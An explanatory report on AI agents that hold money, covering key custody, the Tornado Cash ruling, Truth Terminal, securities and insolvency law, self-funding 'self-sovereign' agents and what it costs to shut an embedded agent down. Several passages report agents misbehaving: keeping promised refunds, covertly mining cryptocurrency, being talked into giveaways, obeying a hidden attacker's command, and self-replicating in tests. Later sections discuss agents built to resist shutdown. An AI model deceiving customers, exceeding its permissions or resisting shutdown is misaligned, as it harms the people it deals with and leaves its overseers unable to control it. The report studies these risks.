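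4. A programmable wallet with limits. The wallet is itself a smart contract, which might let the agent pay up to $300,000 a month to addresses on a list. If the code gives a human the power to cancel the agent's permission, recovery is about as easy as cancelling a card. If it does not, the limit only slows the agent down, and it would need almost three years to pay out $10 million.
5. A key that only the agent can use. The key sits in sealed hardware, and no human can sign a payment. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm*, describe a partnership between ElizaOS, a framework for building agents, and the blockchain network Oasis that lets developers run agents on such hardware.

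With the last arrangement, shutting down the agent does not return the money. If the chip contains the only copy of the key, destroying the chip leaves the coins on the blockchain, and nobody can move them. To recover the money, people would have to get the agent to pay it out before the shutdown, break the hardware's protection, or ask the stablecoin's issuer for help. According to Marino and Juels, issuers' contracts let them freeze or confiscate tokens, whereas accounts on a blockchain generally cannot be frozen.

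Most agents that "hold" a key do not belong in the fifth group. Mao and colleagues describe OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which the language model either controls private keys directly or signs under delegated authority. If the key is in a file on the operator's server, the operator can copy it and move the money in seconds. Everyone else is worse off than if the money were in a bank account, because there is no bank for a court to instruct.

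The ranking measures convenience for the humans in charge, and savers might reasonably prefer the least convenient arrangements, because an operator who can take the money back from the agent can also take it from the savers. Sealed hardware would prevent a dishonest operator from stealing $10 million, which is why Buterin wanted to keep the key away from the machine's owner. But it would also leave an honest operator unable to rescue the money when the agent malfunctions. Requiring several signatures is a reasonable compromise, provided that the people holding the keys are independent of each other and at least one answers to the savers.

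### Van Loon and programs that nobody owns

Someone who loses control of property usually still owns it, as with a sunken ship. The Tornado Cash case concerned whether anyone can own a program that nobody controls.

Judge Willett's opinion (2024) in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* explains how the programs work. A user deposits 100 ether in a pool and receives a secret password, which she later uses to withdraw 100 ether to a different address. If many people use the same pool, an observer cannot tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. At first the developers could change the pools' code. In 2020 they permanently gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, leaving at least twenty of the programs unalterable.

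The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency. The Treasury relied on statutes that let it block property in which a foreign person has an interest. Six users sued over the sanctions.

The Fifth Circuit reasoned that property must be capable of being owned, and that ownership requires at least some power over the thing, typically including the power to exclude others. Because nobody could exclude anyone from the pools, the court concluded that they were not property. Even after the sanctions, the pools remained open to anyone with an internet connection, including the North Koreans. The lower court had compared the programs to a vending machine, which offers a contract to whoever puts in a coin. The appeals court replied that a vending machine has an owner who can restock it, move it or unplug it.

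The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the programs much as an inventor does from a patent. The court found no evidence of this. Some holders of a related token could earn fees, but those fees came through a separate program that could still be changed. The comparison also fails because a patent, unlike the programs at issue, has an owner.

The ruling interprets only particular sanctions laws and binds only the federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" or had an "interest" in the programs. The law firm BCLP points out that many decentralised organisations keep some control over their services, and that the court's reasoning seems not to cover them.

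The court also moved rather quickly from a lack of control to a lack of ownership. Someone who loses the only key to a bitcoin wallet can no longer control the coins, but few lawyers would say she has stopped owning them. The better reason for the result is that the developers deliberately gave up every power over the programs and left them for anyone to use, which looks more like abandoning a thing than losing it.

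The ruling concerned the programs, not the coins inside them. Suppose the $60 million of collateral from the lending fund's borrowers sits in an unalterable smart contract. On the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, the contract is nobody's property. The cryptocurrency in it still belongs to the borrowers, subject to the fund's right to sell it if they default. A court could easily confirm this and still have nobody it could order to release the coins.

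The people who wrote the code can remain responsible even if nobody owns it. A jury convicted Roman Storm, a Tornado Cash developer, of conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations, and prosecutors asked for a retrial on those in October 2026, according to CryptoPotato's *DOJ Pushes for Retrial of Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm*. The article also reports that the Treasury has lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash.

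### Who held Truth Terminal's money

In October 2024 Truth Terminal, an AI account on the social network X, became the first AI millionaire, according to some reports. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, had built it on an open language model from Meta. It posted crude jokes and musings about how ideas spread, including some about an invented religion based on an old internet meme. Cryptocurrency traders responded by creating a token called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT.

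Traders got the chatbot Truth Terminal to give them a wallet address and sent it nearly two million GOAT tokens as a gift, according to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding*. The gift became worth more than $1 million as the price rose. Marino and Juels call Truth Terminal the most famous example of an AI agent with cryptocurrency, and say that its promotion of GOAT raised the token's value.

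The AI had very little control, however. Ayrey posted on X that the wallet "is managed by me" (as translated in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*) and that he would transfer it to a trust or similar entity. He also promised to leave the holdings alone until there was a transparent way to govern them. BeInCrypto also reported that he had custody of the wallet. Both outlets relied on his own statement, but his later conduct fits it. He privately sold the wallet's holding of another token, Fartcoin, on condition that the buyer held the tokens responsibly, as Jakobson reported in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*.

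Ayrey had some control even over the posts. ChainCatcher quotes him as saying that Truth Terminal wrote all of them, but Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* adds that he approved them before they appeared. In Agnew's interview, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey describes choosing among branches of the model's output. Truth Terminal was not an autonomous financial agent as Mao and colleagues define the term, since it neither planned nor executed transactions by itself.

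Ownership is less certain. A program cannot own anything under current law, so the donors must have given their tokens to somebody else or failed to make a gift. Ayrey is the obvious candidate. Burt Helm reported for The Information that before GOAT existed, the investor Marc Andreessen had sent the bot $50,000 in bitcoin, apparently to help fund Ayrey's project. A donor who meant the tokens for the bot's upkeep might argue that Ayrey had to spend them on that. CryptoRank reports that a review left Ayrey legally responsible for the wallet, much as some proposed laws would assign an AI's assets to a human. It also reports that he set up a foundation and a treasury for the bot.

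Nobody seems to have had a claim on Truth Terminal's wallet. People who bought GOAT owned their own tokens and had no right to a share of the tokens in that wallet. If Ayrey had deleted the model, the price of GOAT might have collapsed and many people might have lost money, but he would probably have owed them nothing for that alone.

### Three kinds of payout

The fund pays the average saver $25 a month, and the bank transfer looks the same whether it is payment of a debt, a return on an investment or a gift. The terms the saver accepted determine which it is.

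If the fund promised 6% a year, each $25 payment is a debt. Stopping the agent does not cancel the debt, and a saver who isn't paid can sue. If the fund promised a share of whatever profit it makes, she is an investor and may be owed nothing for a month without profit. She still has a right to her share of what the fund is worth. In many companies the directors decide whether to pay a dividend, but once they have properly declared one, shareholders can usually claim it as a debt.

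A person who receives a discretionary gift has no right to another. Suppose the fund's agent also gives a student $500 a month because it has instructions to support education. She cannot sue when the payments stop. There may be an exception if the agent promised to pay until she graduated and she gave up a job in reliance on that promise. US courts sometimes enforce such promises to prevent injustice, but they would first have to decide whether the agent's promise counted as the fund's.

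Whether a payment is a debt or a gift is a poor guide to how much people suffer when it ends. The student may need her $500 gift far more than a saver needs the $25 she is owed, and both may oppose a shutdown. But the operator can budget for the debts and lawfully ignore the gifts.

### When a share in an agent's profits is a security

In the United States, anyone who sells a security to the public must register the offer with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish information about it, unless an exemption applies. Securities include "investment contracts", a term the Supreme Court defined in SEC v. W.J. Howey Co. in 1946. Howey sold strips of a Florida orange grove, mostly to people who knew nothing about farming, and offered a contract for an affiliate to tend the trees and sell the fruit. The court held that the buyers were investing in the company's business.

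Under the Howey test, an arrangement is an investment contract if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. The savers invest money, and the fund pools it, so they gain or lose together. They expect a return and do none of the work. The promised 6% counts as profit even though it is fixed, because the Supreme Court held in SEC v. Edwards (2004) that profits include fixed returns.

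The doubtful element is "the efforts of others", because an AI agent does the daily work. A promoter might argue that software makes no efforts in the legal sense. The SEC faced a similar argument in its 2017 report on The DAO, an organisation that ran on smart contracts. The DAO sold tokens in 2016 for ether worth about $150 million. Token holders would vote on which projects to finance and would share in the profits. An attacker drained about a third of the ether before The DAO had financed any projects.

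The SEC concluded that The DAO's tokens were securities after examining who controlled the organisation. The company Slock.it had created and promoted The DAO, and its chosen "curators" decided which proposals could go to a vote. Token holders were numerous, scattered and mostly anonymous to each other, so their votes gave them little control. The SEC brought no charges, but it warned that automating an organisation does not exempt it from securities law.

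The same approach would probably cover the lending fund, because its operator chooses the language model, writes the instructions, fixes faults and advertises the returns. The case would be harder if a developer launched the agent and then did nothing more. Courts have disagreed about promoters who do all their work before the sale. In 1996 a federal appeals court held that shares in the life insurance of terminally ill people were not securities, because after the sale the profits depended mainly on when the insured people died. In 2005 another appeals court rejected this distinction between work done before the sale and work done after it. Unlike a life insurance policy, the agent would keep making lending decisions, and a court might well treat those decisions as the developer's continuing efforts.

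The fund has a close precedent in BlockFi, a human-run business that pooled customers' cryptocurrency deposits, lent them out and paid the customers monthly interest. In 2022 the SEC charged BlockFi with selling unregistered securities, and the company agreed to pay $100 million to the SEC and US states without admitting or denying the findings.

The SEC has since become friendlier to cryptocurrency. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said in November 2025 that he thought most tokens then on the market were not securities in themselves, and that an investment contract attached to a token can end. The change helps people who trade tokens with no continuing promise behind them, but Atkins kept the Howey test, so it does little for a fund that takes savings and promises a return.

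Breaking the registration rules can create new claims just when the agent stops. A buyer of an unregistered security can generally sue the seller within a year to return it and recover the price plus interest, less any income received. If all the savers had joined within the past year, they could demand almost $50 million. The fund has $10 million of that in cash and has lent the rest to bakers and other small businesses for up to five or six years.

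### What a fund manager owes the savers

Someone who manages other people's investments for pay usually owes them more than the contract states. Under the US Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an adviser owes its clients a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care includes monitoring the investments for as long as the relationship requires. Under the duty of loyalty, the adviser must not put its own interests ahead of the client's, and must disclose conflicts fully enough for the client to consent to them.

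These duties fall on the company that runs the agent, since software cannot owe a duty. Suppose the operator earns a 1% fee on each new loan and tells the agent to increase the operator's income. The agent may start lending to weaker borrowers, because a $20,000 loan brings in $200 whether or not the borrower repays it. The operator would then have a conflict of interest that no employee had noticed. To meet its duty of care, it would have to check what the agent was doing, not only the monthly payouts, which could look healthy for a year or two.

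Registered advisers with custody of client money or securities must generally keep them with a qualified custodian, such as a bank or broker. A private key that only the agent can use would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

The Act may not apply. It covers advice about securities, and ordinary loans to small businesses often are not securities, even if the savers' stakes in the fund are. Also, the adviser's client is usually the fund, not each saver. If the savers have only lent money to the fund company at 6%, the company mainly owes them repayment on the agreed terms. A saver who wants a manager legally bound to look after her interests should check for a trust or a regulated fund before she pays in.

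### Who gets paid if the money runs out

When a company fails, a liquidator collects its assets and pays its creditors in a fixed order. Lenders with security over particular assets usually have first claim on those assets. The costs of the liquidation and certain wages and taxes come next, then ordinary creditors, who share what remains in proportion to their claims. Shareholders receive whatever is left, and people who only expected a gift from the company receive nothing.

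Money that the company holds on trust does not belong to it, so it stays outside this queue. Suppose the fund company also owes $30 million to the suppliers of an unrelated business, and both businesses fail. After costs, the fund's loans and cash bring in $30 million and the other business brings in nothing. The savers had put in $50 million, an average of $5,000 each.

| The savers' legal position | Savers receive in total | Average saver receives |
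|---|---|---|
| Beneficiaries of a trust, with assets kept separate | $30 million | $3,000 |
| Ordinary creditors of the company | $18.75 million | $1,875 |
| Shareholders of the company | $0 | $0 |

Savers may not know whether they own their assets or are only owed them. The cryptocurrency lender Celsius had about 600,000 interest-bearing "Earn" accounts, holding some $4.2 billion, when it collapsed in 2022. Many customers thought the coins were theirs. In January 2023, a US bankruptcy court ruled that the coins belonged to Celsius because customers had accepted terms of use that transferred title, which left the customers as unsecured creditors.

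A liquidator can also reclaim some recent payments. US law allows this for certain payments to creditors in the 90 days before bankruptcy, and for gifts that an insolvent company made in the previous two years. The savers' $25 payments would normally be too small to pursue, but the student's $500 gifts might not be.

All of this assumes that the liquidator can get at the assets. A court order can transfer the fund company's title to the liquidator, and a bank will act on that order, but sealed hardware will not. If only the agent can use the key, nobody can distribute the $10 million, even if the savers' claims rank high.

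### Reversing a wrong payout

Agents can also pay the wrong people or pay too much. Marino and Juels describe an OpenClaw agent named Lobstar Wilde that mistakenly sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a cryptocurrency tip of about $100. The law in many countries lets a giver recover a gift made by serious mistake, but the giver has to find the recipient first.

Compound, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum through which people lend and borrow cryptocurrency, had this problem on a larger scale in September 2021. It rewards users with a token called COMP, and that month COMP holders voted for an update to the reward program. The update had a fault that let some users collect far more COMP than they had earned, worth tens of millions of dollars in total.

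No one could stop the payouts immediately, because Compound had no emergency switch for the rewards and any change to the code required a vote and a waiting period that together took about a week. In the meantime, anyone could read about the fault. A few days after the fault appeared, somebody used a public function to move another large batch of COMP into the faulty program, where users could collect it too.

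Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, was left to ask the recipients to return the tokens and keep 10% as a reward. He said that otherwise their gains would be reported to the tax authorities as income, but apologised for the threat after an angry response. Some recipients returned their tokens and others kept them.

Conventional payments can be hard to recover too. In August 2020 Citibank accidentally sent about $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, and some of them refused to return roughly $500 million. Citibank lost at trial but won on appeal, two years after the payment. However, Citibank knew who had the money, and a court could order those investment firms to repay it, whereas many of Compound's recipients were known only by their blockchain addresses.

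The lending fund is better placed than Compound to recover an overpayment because it knows its savers' names. Suppose its agent misplaces a decimal point and pays the average saver $250 one month instead of $25. The fund pays out $2.5 million, which is $2.25 million too much. If its terms allow, it can recover the excess by withholding each saver's next nine monthly payments. If the operator has shut the agent down and ended the payouts, the fund would have to ask 10,000 people to send back an average of $225 each, and suing those who refused would cost more than they owe.

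## Agents that fund themselves and that no single party can stop

The lending fund's operator rents the server its agent runs on. If the operator stops paying the rent, the agent soon stops. But if the agent paid the rent from its own income and could move to another company's machines when a host closed its account, it would keep running even if the operator abandoned it, went bankrupt or died.

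In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call AI systems that keep themselves running without human help "self-sovereign agents". They do not claim that a complete example exists, but they think one is possible in the near term.

### Four properties and four levels

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent by four properties:

- Operational independence: it uses tools, runs programs and deals with services without real-time human oversight.
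- Resource autonomy: it acquires and spends enough money or computing credit to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself on other infrastructure, so no single actor can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools when its surroundings change.

"Sovereign" describes how an agent pays for and maintains itself, so a sovereign agent does not have to choose its own goals. Qu and colleagues consider only agents that pursue an objective their developer set, such as steady revenue, and they assume that language models are not self-conscious.

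They arrange the path to these properties in four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | Who can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with resources that a sponsor supplies | The sponsor, by ending the program or cancelling its credentials |
| 2. Self-funding | Hold and spend money, with enough income to cover its costs | The host, or whoever controls the account it runs under, however rich the agent is |
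| 3. Replicating | Start copies of itself on other machines | No single host; several would have to act |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revise its own strategies, tools and code | No single organisation, and the agent adapts to countermeasures |

Mao and colleagues' levels, described earlier, measure how closely humans supervise an agent's payments. The lending agent is at Level 3 on their scale but only at Level 1 on the scale used here, because the operator provides its server.

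At Level 3, the agent survives if new copies start faster than other parties can remove them. If hosts together remove twelve copies a week and only ten start, the agent eventually disappears, even though no host could have stopped it alone.

One person may still be able to stop a Level 3 agent by taking its money. If all the copies draw on one wallet that the developer also controls, he can withdraw the funds and leave them unable to pay for hosting. Qu and colleagues describe two alternatives in which each copy has its own wallet and either keeps everything it earns or keeps what it needs and pays the developer a share of any surplus. They expect developers to prefer the arrangements that bring them an income, so early self-funding agents will probably have an owner who collects the profits, though only some of those owners will be able to cut off the money.

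### The break-even condition

An agent is self-funding if its expected income over some period covers its operating costs. Qu and colleagues count five costs: inference (running the language model), outside tools, hosting, transaction fees, and work wasted on failures and retries.

Suppose an agent writes product descriptions for online shops at $1.50 each and sells 400 in an average week.

| | Dollars per week |
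|---|---|
| Income | 600 |
| Inference | 280 |
| Tools | 60 |
| Hosting | 40 |
| Transaction fees | 20 |
| Failures and retries | 80 |
| Total costs | 480 |
| Surplus | 120 |

The agent covers its costs, but anyone can rent the same language model and offer the same service. If competitors push the price down to $1.10, the agent's weekly income falls to $440 and it loses $40 a week. With $1,000 in savings, it would last 25 weeks.

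An agent can also meet the condition on average and still run out of money. If its only customer pays $2,600 at the end of every fifth week, the agent earns an average of $520 a week, which is more than it spends. But it needs $2,400 to cover its costs until the first payment. If it starts with $1,000, it cannot pay its bills in the third week.

An agent that manages assets may keep running for a long time even if it earns nothing. The lending fund pays all its loan interest to the savers, which leaves nothing to pay for the model or the server. But the agent also has access to $10 million in cash, which would cover its running costs of $480 a week for about 400 years. The host would get paid even though the money belongs to other people.

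### What agents have earned so far

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can do many kinds of paid work. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI bought samples of finished work from freelancers in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. The resulting set contains 240 projects, worth $143,991 at the prices the professionals reported (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The average project took a professional 28.9 hours and cost $633. Each agent received the original brief and files. Three evaluators then compared its work with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would have accepted it.

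In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. These were mostly cheap jobs, about six projects worth $1,720 in total, or less than $300 each on average. Across all the agents, nearly half of the work was poor and more than a third was incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

Scores have risen quickly since then. For the newer results, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) dates to July 2026, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The new tests also gave the models stronger supporting software, according to the Center for AI Safety's announcement, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, so better models do not explain the whole increase.

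Qu and colleagues cite the index as showing that agents can complete projects on the freelance site Upwork. This overstates the result, because the agents redid old jobs and no client hired them. They did not have to find customers, answer complaints or collect payment, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires dealing with a client. The earnings figure also leaves out the cost of running the agents. With a success rate of 16.1%, an agent would pay for about six attempts for every one that a client accepted, and the clients who rejected its work would probably not hire it again.

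Evidence of what agents earn is mostly anecdotal. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, according to its builder. They also report that one model developer, MiniMax, puts the cost of running its model at about a dollar an hour. At that rate, running an agent around the clock for a week would cost $168, most of the $200.

Tests in which a model runs a shop come closer to covering a whole business. In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs released in February 2025, a model runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets the prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with $844 for a human who tried the task once. But its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. In another run, it wrongly concluded that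 the business had closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

Andon Labs later extended the simulation to a full year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned its $500 into about $8,000 on average, but Andon Labs found that it had sometimes promised customers refunds and then kept the money. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent whose survival depends on revenue may discover that cheating earns more than honest work, and the withheld refunds are a small example. They think safety training can reduce this tendency but not remove it.

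Human customers proved harder to handle than simulated ones. In Anthropic's Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025, while people did the physical work. Employees talked Claude into discounts, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. In a second phase later that year, newer models and stricter procedures eliminated most of the loss-making weeks. But Wall Street Journal reporters who tried a version of the shop persuaded it to give away its stock, and it ended more than $1,000 in the red.

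### Spore.fun

Spore.fun is the closest thing to a population of self-funding agents. Marvin Tong of Phala Network, a provider of sealed hardware, launched it in 2024. Its agents have their own wallets and social-media accounts, and they issue cryptocurrency tokens to pay for their upkeep. Under the rules described in *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent can produce two offspring when the total value of its tokens reaches $500,000. Its token holders vote on what the offspring will be like, and agents that do badly die out.

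Botao Amber Hu and a colleague observed the agents in this setting without running a controlled experiment. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) points out that markets and online attention determined which agents did well, whereas most AI research relies on fixed tests. A later paper, Hu and Fangting's *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), summarises the findings: some agents survived and others went extinct, some exploited the platform's rules, and descendants came to behave differently from one another.

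The study shows that agents can attract money from the public, but this is weak evidence that they can support themselves. The threshold for reproduction is a valuation, which is the current price of a token multiplied by the number of tokens that will ever exist. A billion tokens at a twentieth of a cent each are valued at $500,000, even if buyers have spent only a few thousand dollars. Buyers of such tokens are also usually betting on the price, not paying for a service. Qu and colleagues note that most agents of this type depend on a single source of income, typically joke tokens, and could lose it if a platform changed its policies.

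Few projects are trying anything more ambitious. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, lists self-sustaining agents with their own tokens among the areas with the least existing work. Qu and colleagues accept that the costs are an obstacle for now, but argue that an agent needs only one profitable niche and that running costs keep falling. The rise in the Remote Labor Index has made this argument more persuasive since they wrote it in April 2026.

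### Who runs the servers

An agent that funds itself may still be easy to stop. Companies that sell wallets for agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous by letting it keep running on its own. A survey by Allen and colleagues, which comes mainly from IC3, an academic cryptocurrency research group, lists this claim among the field's misconceptions.

They trace the confusion to two meanings of "autonomous". AI researchers call a system autonomous if it acts on what it perceives and learns, rather than only following fixed rules. Blockchain developers use the word for programs that resist tampering, censorship and shutdown. A wallet provides neither kind of autonomy. It lets the agent pay without asking a human each time, but so does access to a bank account. Whoever runs the agent's servers can still turn them off.

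Smart contracts can resist shutdown because many computers run them at once. But Allen and colleagues estimate that computing on a blockchain can cost several orders of magnitude more than renting ordinary servers, so an agent's language model has to run elsewhere. No one may be able to seize the agent's money, but the owner of the machine that runs its model can still unplug it, even if the hardware is sealed.

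Developers can use sealed hardware to give up control of an agent for a limited time. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes tee_hee_he, an agent whose X password and private key existed only inside sealed hardware. Its developers could not post or make payments as the agent during the experiment, but a timed release let them recover the credentials later.

Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, go further and write that no human can interfere with the agents on Spore.fun or stop them. It is more plausible that no human can interfere with a running agent than that no human can stop it. Whether one company could halt an agent depends on how many independent suppliers of computing power the agent can use and whether its program can restart elsewhere without help.

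### The warning about unstoppable agents

Allen and colleagues are sceptical about wallets, but they take seriously the prospect of "unstoppable autonomous agents". Someone might release one deliberately, or an ordinary service agent might escape its restrictions and copy itself.

They cite evidence that parts of this are already possible. In one set of tests, models made working copies of themselves on the machine they were running on. In a second set, models completed many of the tasks involved in spreading to outside infrastructure but not the whole process, and they had particular trouble with identity checks. The second set dates from 2025, so current models may be able to do more.

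Such an agent could cause harm even if its developer meant well, because the rewards used in training only roughly match what people want. Allen and colleagues also point to instrumental convergence, which means that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and continued operation. A self-funding agent has an obvious reason to seek both. The survey leaves open how anyone could reliably detect and shut down such an agent when no single party can intervene.

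Qu and colleagues argue that even a sensible developer might have a reason to build an agent he cannot control. Platforms often suspend accounts or change their terms, so an agent that depends less on any one platform could be a safer source of income. Other people might release an agent as an experiment or for ideological reasons, and legal penalties may not deter someone nobody can identify. Qu and colleagues also argue that cloud companies and governments can affect how common such agents become, but not whether they exist.

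That last argument is a large concession, because a few unstoppable agents with little money and poor access to computing power would be much less dangerous than thousands with plenty of both. Qu and colleagues reply that early computer viruses were rare too. But a self-sovereign agent has to pay for each copy of itself, whereas viruses spread on machines whose owners paid for the electricity.

### Marino and Juels on autonomy, anonymity and automaticity

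Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency and smart contracts give AI agents new ways to do harm. Juels also co-edited the IC3 survey, so their warning and the survey's are not independent. In their main example, a person tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it likes, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Their argument depends on four properties of blockchains.

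A blockchain has no central authority, so its users generally cannot stop another user's transfer unless they control most of the network. Marino and Juels acknowledge that exchanges and stablecoin issuers can intervene, as a later section explains. This is a large exception for AI agents because they mostly spend stablecoins.

Transfers and smart contracts are also usually permanent, so mistakes and frauds are hard to undo. But some contracts include an emergency exit, and Ethereum's users once reversed a theft.

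Users appear under pseudonyms, so it is hard to link a harmful contract to the agent that wrote it or to tell an agent from a human. But investigators can search a permanent public record, and exchanges often know who their customers are.

Because a smart contract pays automatically, a supplier can work for an agent without trusting it, or even knowing that it is an agent. This only works if the contract can verify that the supplier has delivered. It can easily check a transfer of tokens, but it needs an outside source of information to check an event in the physical world. Allen and colleagues suggest that the AI models behind such sources could refuse requests that look criminal.

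Marino and Juels add that AI agents make mistakes and may pursue goals nobody intended, that criminals can misuse them, and that they can operate at great speed and scale. From these premises they derive three dangers. "Autonomy" means people may be unable to stop or undo what an agent does with cryptocurrency. "Anonymity" means they may be unable to trace it, which also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. "Automaticity" means guaranteed payment may help an agent recruit suppliers and accomplices. The pyramid scheme could keep attracting victims after someone had switched off the agent, and people could still claim a reward that the agent had offered through a smart contract.

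Marino and Juels argue that agents' errors, scale and unintended goals create a new category of harm when combined with blockchains, rather than familiar blockchain crimes with a new culprit. "New category" seems too strong, because a human fraudster can already launch a contract that outlasts him. The difference is that an agent might launch one when no human intended a fraud. Marino and Juels report that Alibaba researchers found one of their agents opening hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, which nobody had told it to do.

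They also describe how an attacker secretly gave a command to an agent called AIxbt, which then sent him about $100,000 in ether. Neither that theft nor Lobstar Wilde's mistaken payment involved an agent that people had tried and failed to switch off. The strongest part of the argument is therefore that turning off an agent does not turn off its smart contracts.

### When the principal dies

An agent can keep running after its principal dies, even if someone else could easily stop it. Suppose a hobbyist runs a trading agent on a rented server and dies. If he paid for the server by card, his bank eventually cancels the card and the host turns off the server. If the agent pays from its own wallet, the host keeps getting paid and has no reason to investigate. The host could stop the agent in a minute, but the agent might run for years because nobody who could stop it knows that anything is wrong.

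Under common law, a principal's death generally ends an agent's authority, and the principal's property passes to the estate. The executor could ask the host to close the account if she knew about it, but she would still need the private key to get at the money.

Hu and Fangting call agents in this position "feral", like domestic animals that have gone wild. Their paper is speculative design, which explores a possible future by inventing objects or documents from it, so it offers ideas and not evidence. They point out that nothing on a blockchain changes when an agent's owner dies or loses his key, or when the members of an organisation that owns one stop voting. The agent keeps running, but nobody checks whether its behaviour is drifting. Running out of money may not stop it permanently, because anyone can revive it years later by sending it funds.

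Hu and Fangting invent a technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every such agent to have a human owner and a named heir. If the heir does not come forward after the owner dies, registered humans elect someone to take over. They then look for ways to defeat their own rule. Thieves could fake a living owner's death to take over that person's agents, so the system needs more witnesses and waiting periods. Each safeguard brings back an institution that blockchains were supposed to replace. In their last scenario, an agent meets all the requirements with a human owner who does not exist.

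Hu and Long imagine a protocol for people who want their agents to outlive them. It activates an agent after several sources confirm its principal's death, unless the principal shows any sign of life. After that, nobody can change the agent's instructions, and the agent can end only in a way the principal agreed to beforehand. The agent spends no more than the return on its endowment, so an agent that cost $480 a week would need about $624,000 earning 4% a year.

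Hu and Long let people draft these instructions on a public website and test them in a simulation, but have never activated an agent. One participant wanted an agent to retouch their photographs forever. Another, from a tradition of ancestor veneration in China, wanted an agent to bless the grandchildren each year. The grandchildren would send it cryptocurrency as an offering, and it would spend the money on its own upkeep. That agent would not need to sell anything, because its income would come from people who wanted it to keep running.

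Hu and Long mention the rule against perpetuities, which limits how long trusts can last because common-law judges feared that the dead would control property indefinitely. Courts can enforce the rule because a trust has trustees who must obey them, but an agent that nobody can instruct has no equivalent of a trustee.

### The DAO

The theft from The DAO in 2016 is the best-known case in which people acting together stopped something that no single party could stop. The DAO, the investment organisation whose tokens the SEC later examined, was a set of smart contracts on Ethereum and had no AI. Its code let members withdraw their share of the ether, but it sent the ether before reducing the member's balance. On 17 June, an attacker's program began repeating the same withdrawal request before the balance changed. It took about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million.

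The DAO's developers could see this happening but had no built-in way to stop it. Volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether to safety. The attacker could not spend the stolen ether immediately, because The DAO's rules held it in a linked contract for about four weeks.

During those weeks, Ethereum's users argued about what to do. Developers first proposed an update that would freeze the stolen ether, but dropped it after finding a security flaw in it. The remaining option was a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that takes effect only for participants who install the new software. The fork would move the ether to a contract from which The DAO's members could claim refunds. Supporters wanted to return the money to its owners, while opponents said that a record people could rewrite after a theft was no more trustworthy than a bank.

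Most participants adopted the change on 20 July 2016, and the members could claim their money. A minority continued with the old software. Their version of the blockchain became Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the coins.

The rescue depended on unusual circumstances. The four-week delay gave people time to organise, and the network was only a year old. The DAO held roughly 14% of all ether, so much of the community had a direct interest in the outcome. The lending fund's borrowers have $60 million in collateral, about as much as the attacker took, but that would be a tiny fraction of the value on Ethereum today, so the network's users would be unlikely to rewrite its history to help 2,000 small businesses.

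A hard fork would also do less against an AI agent than it did against the thief. It can move assets on the blockchain, but it cannot turn off a language model on somebody's server or cancel a loan the agent has already agreed to. If a fork took all of a self-funding agent's money, the agent would stop when it could no longer pay its host, unless someone sent it more.

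## What it costs to switch an embedded agent off

The lending fund's operator could stop its agent within a minute by closing one server account, without a hard fork. But 10,000 savers and 2,000 borrowers depend on the agent, and stopping it would cost them money. An agent is embedded when people depend on it in this way, and those who could stop it have to weigh the harm of stopping it against the harm of letting it run.

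### Four ways to stop an agent

"Switching off" can mean at least four different things.

| Action | What the operator does | Effect on the lending fund |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Halts the agent but keeps its data and credentials, so that it can resume | Payouts and new loans stop for a while |
| Revoking access | Cancels the agent's power over the account or wallet | The agent can no longer move money, but it can still deal with applicants |
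| Terminating | Ends every copy of the agent for good | The loans and debts continue, with nobody to administer them |
| Winding down | Settles the contracts, assets and payouts or hands them over, then ends the agent | Savers and borrowers deal with someone else until the last loan is repaid |

Pausing the agent for a few days is usually harmless. But the fund still owes its savers interest during a pause, and some consequences start automatically. The smart contract described earlier sells borrowers' security after 30 days without payment reports, so a six-week pause could set it off.

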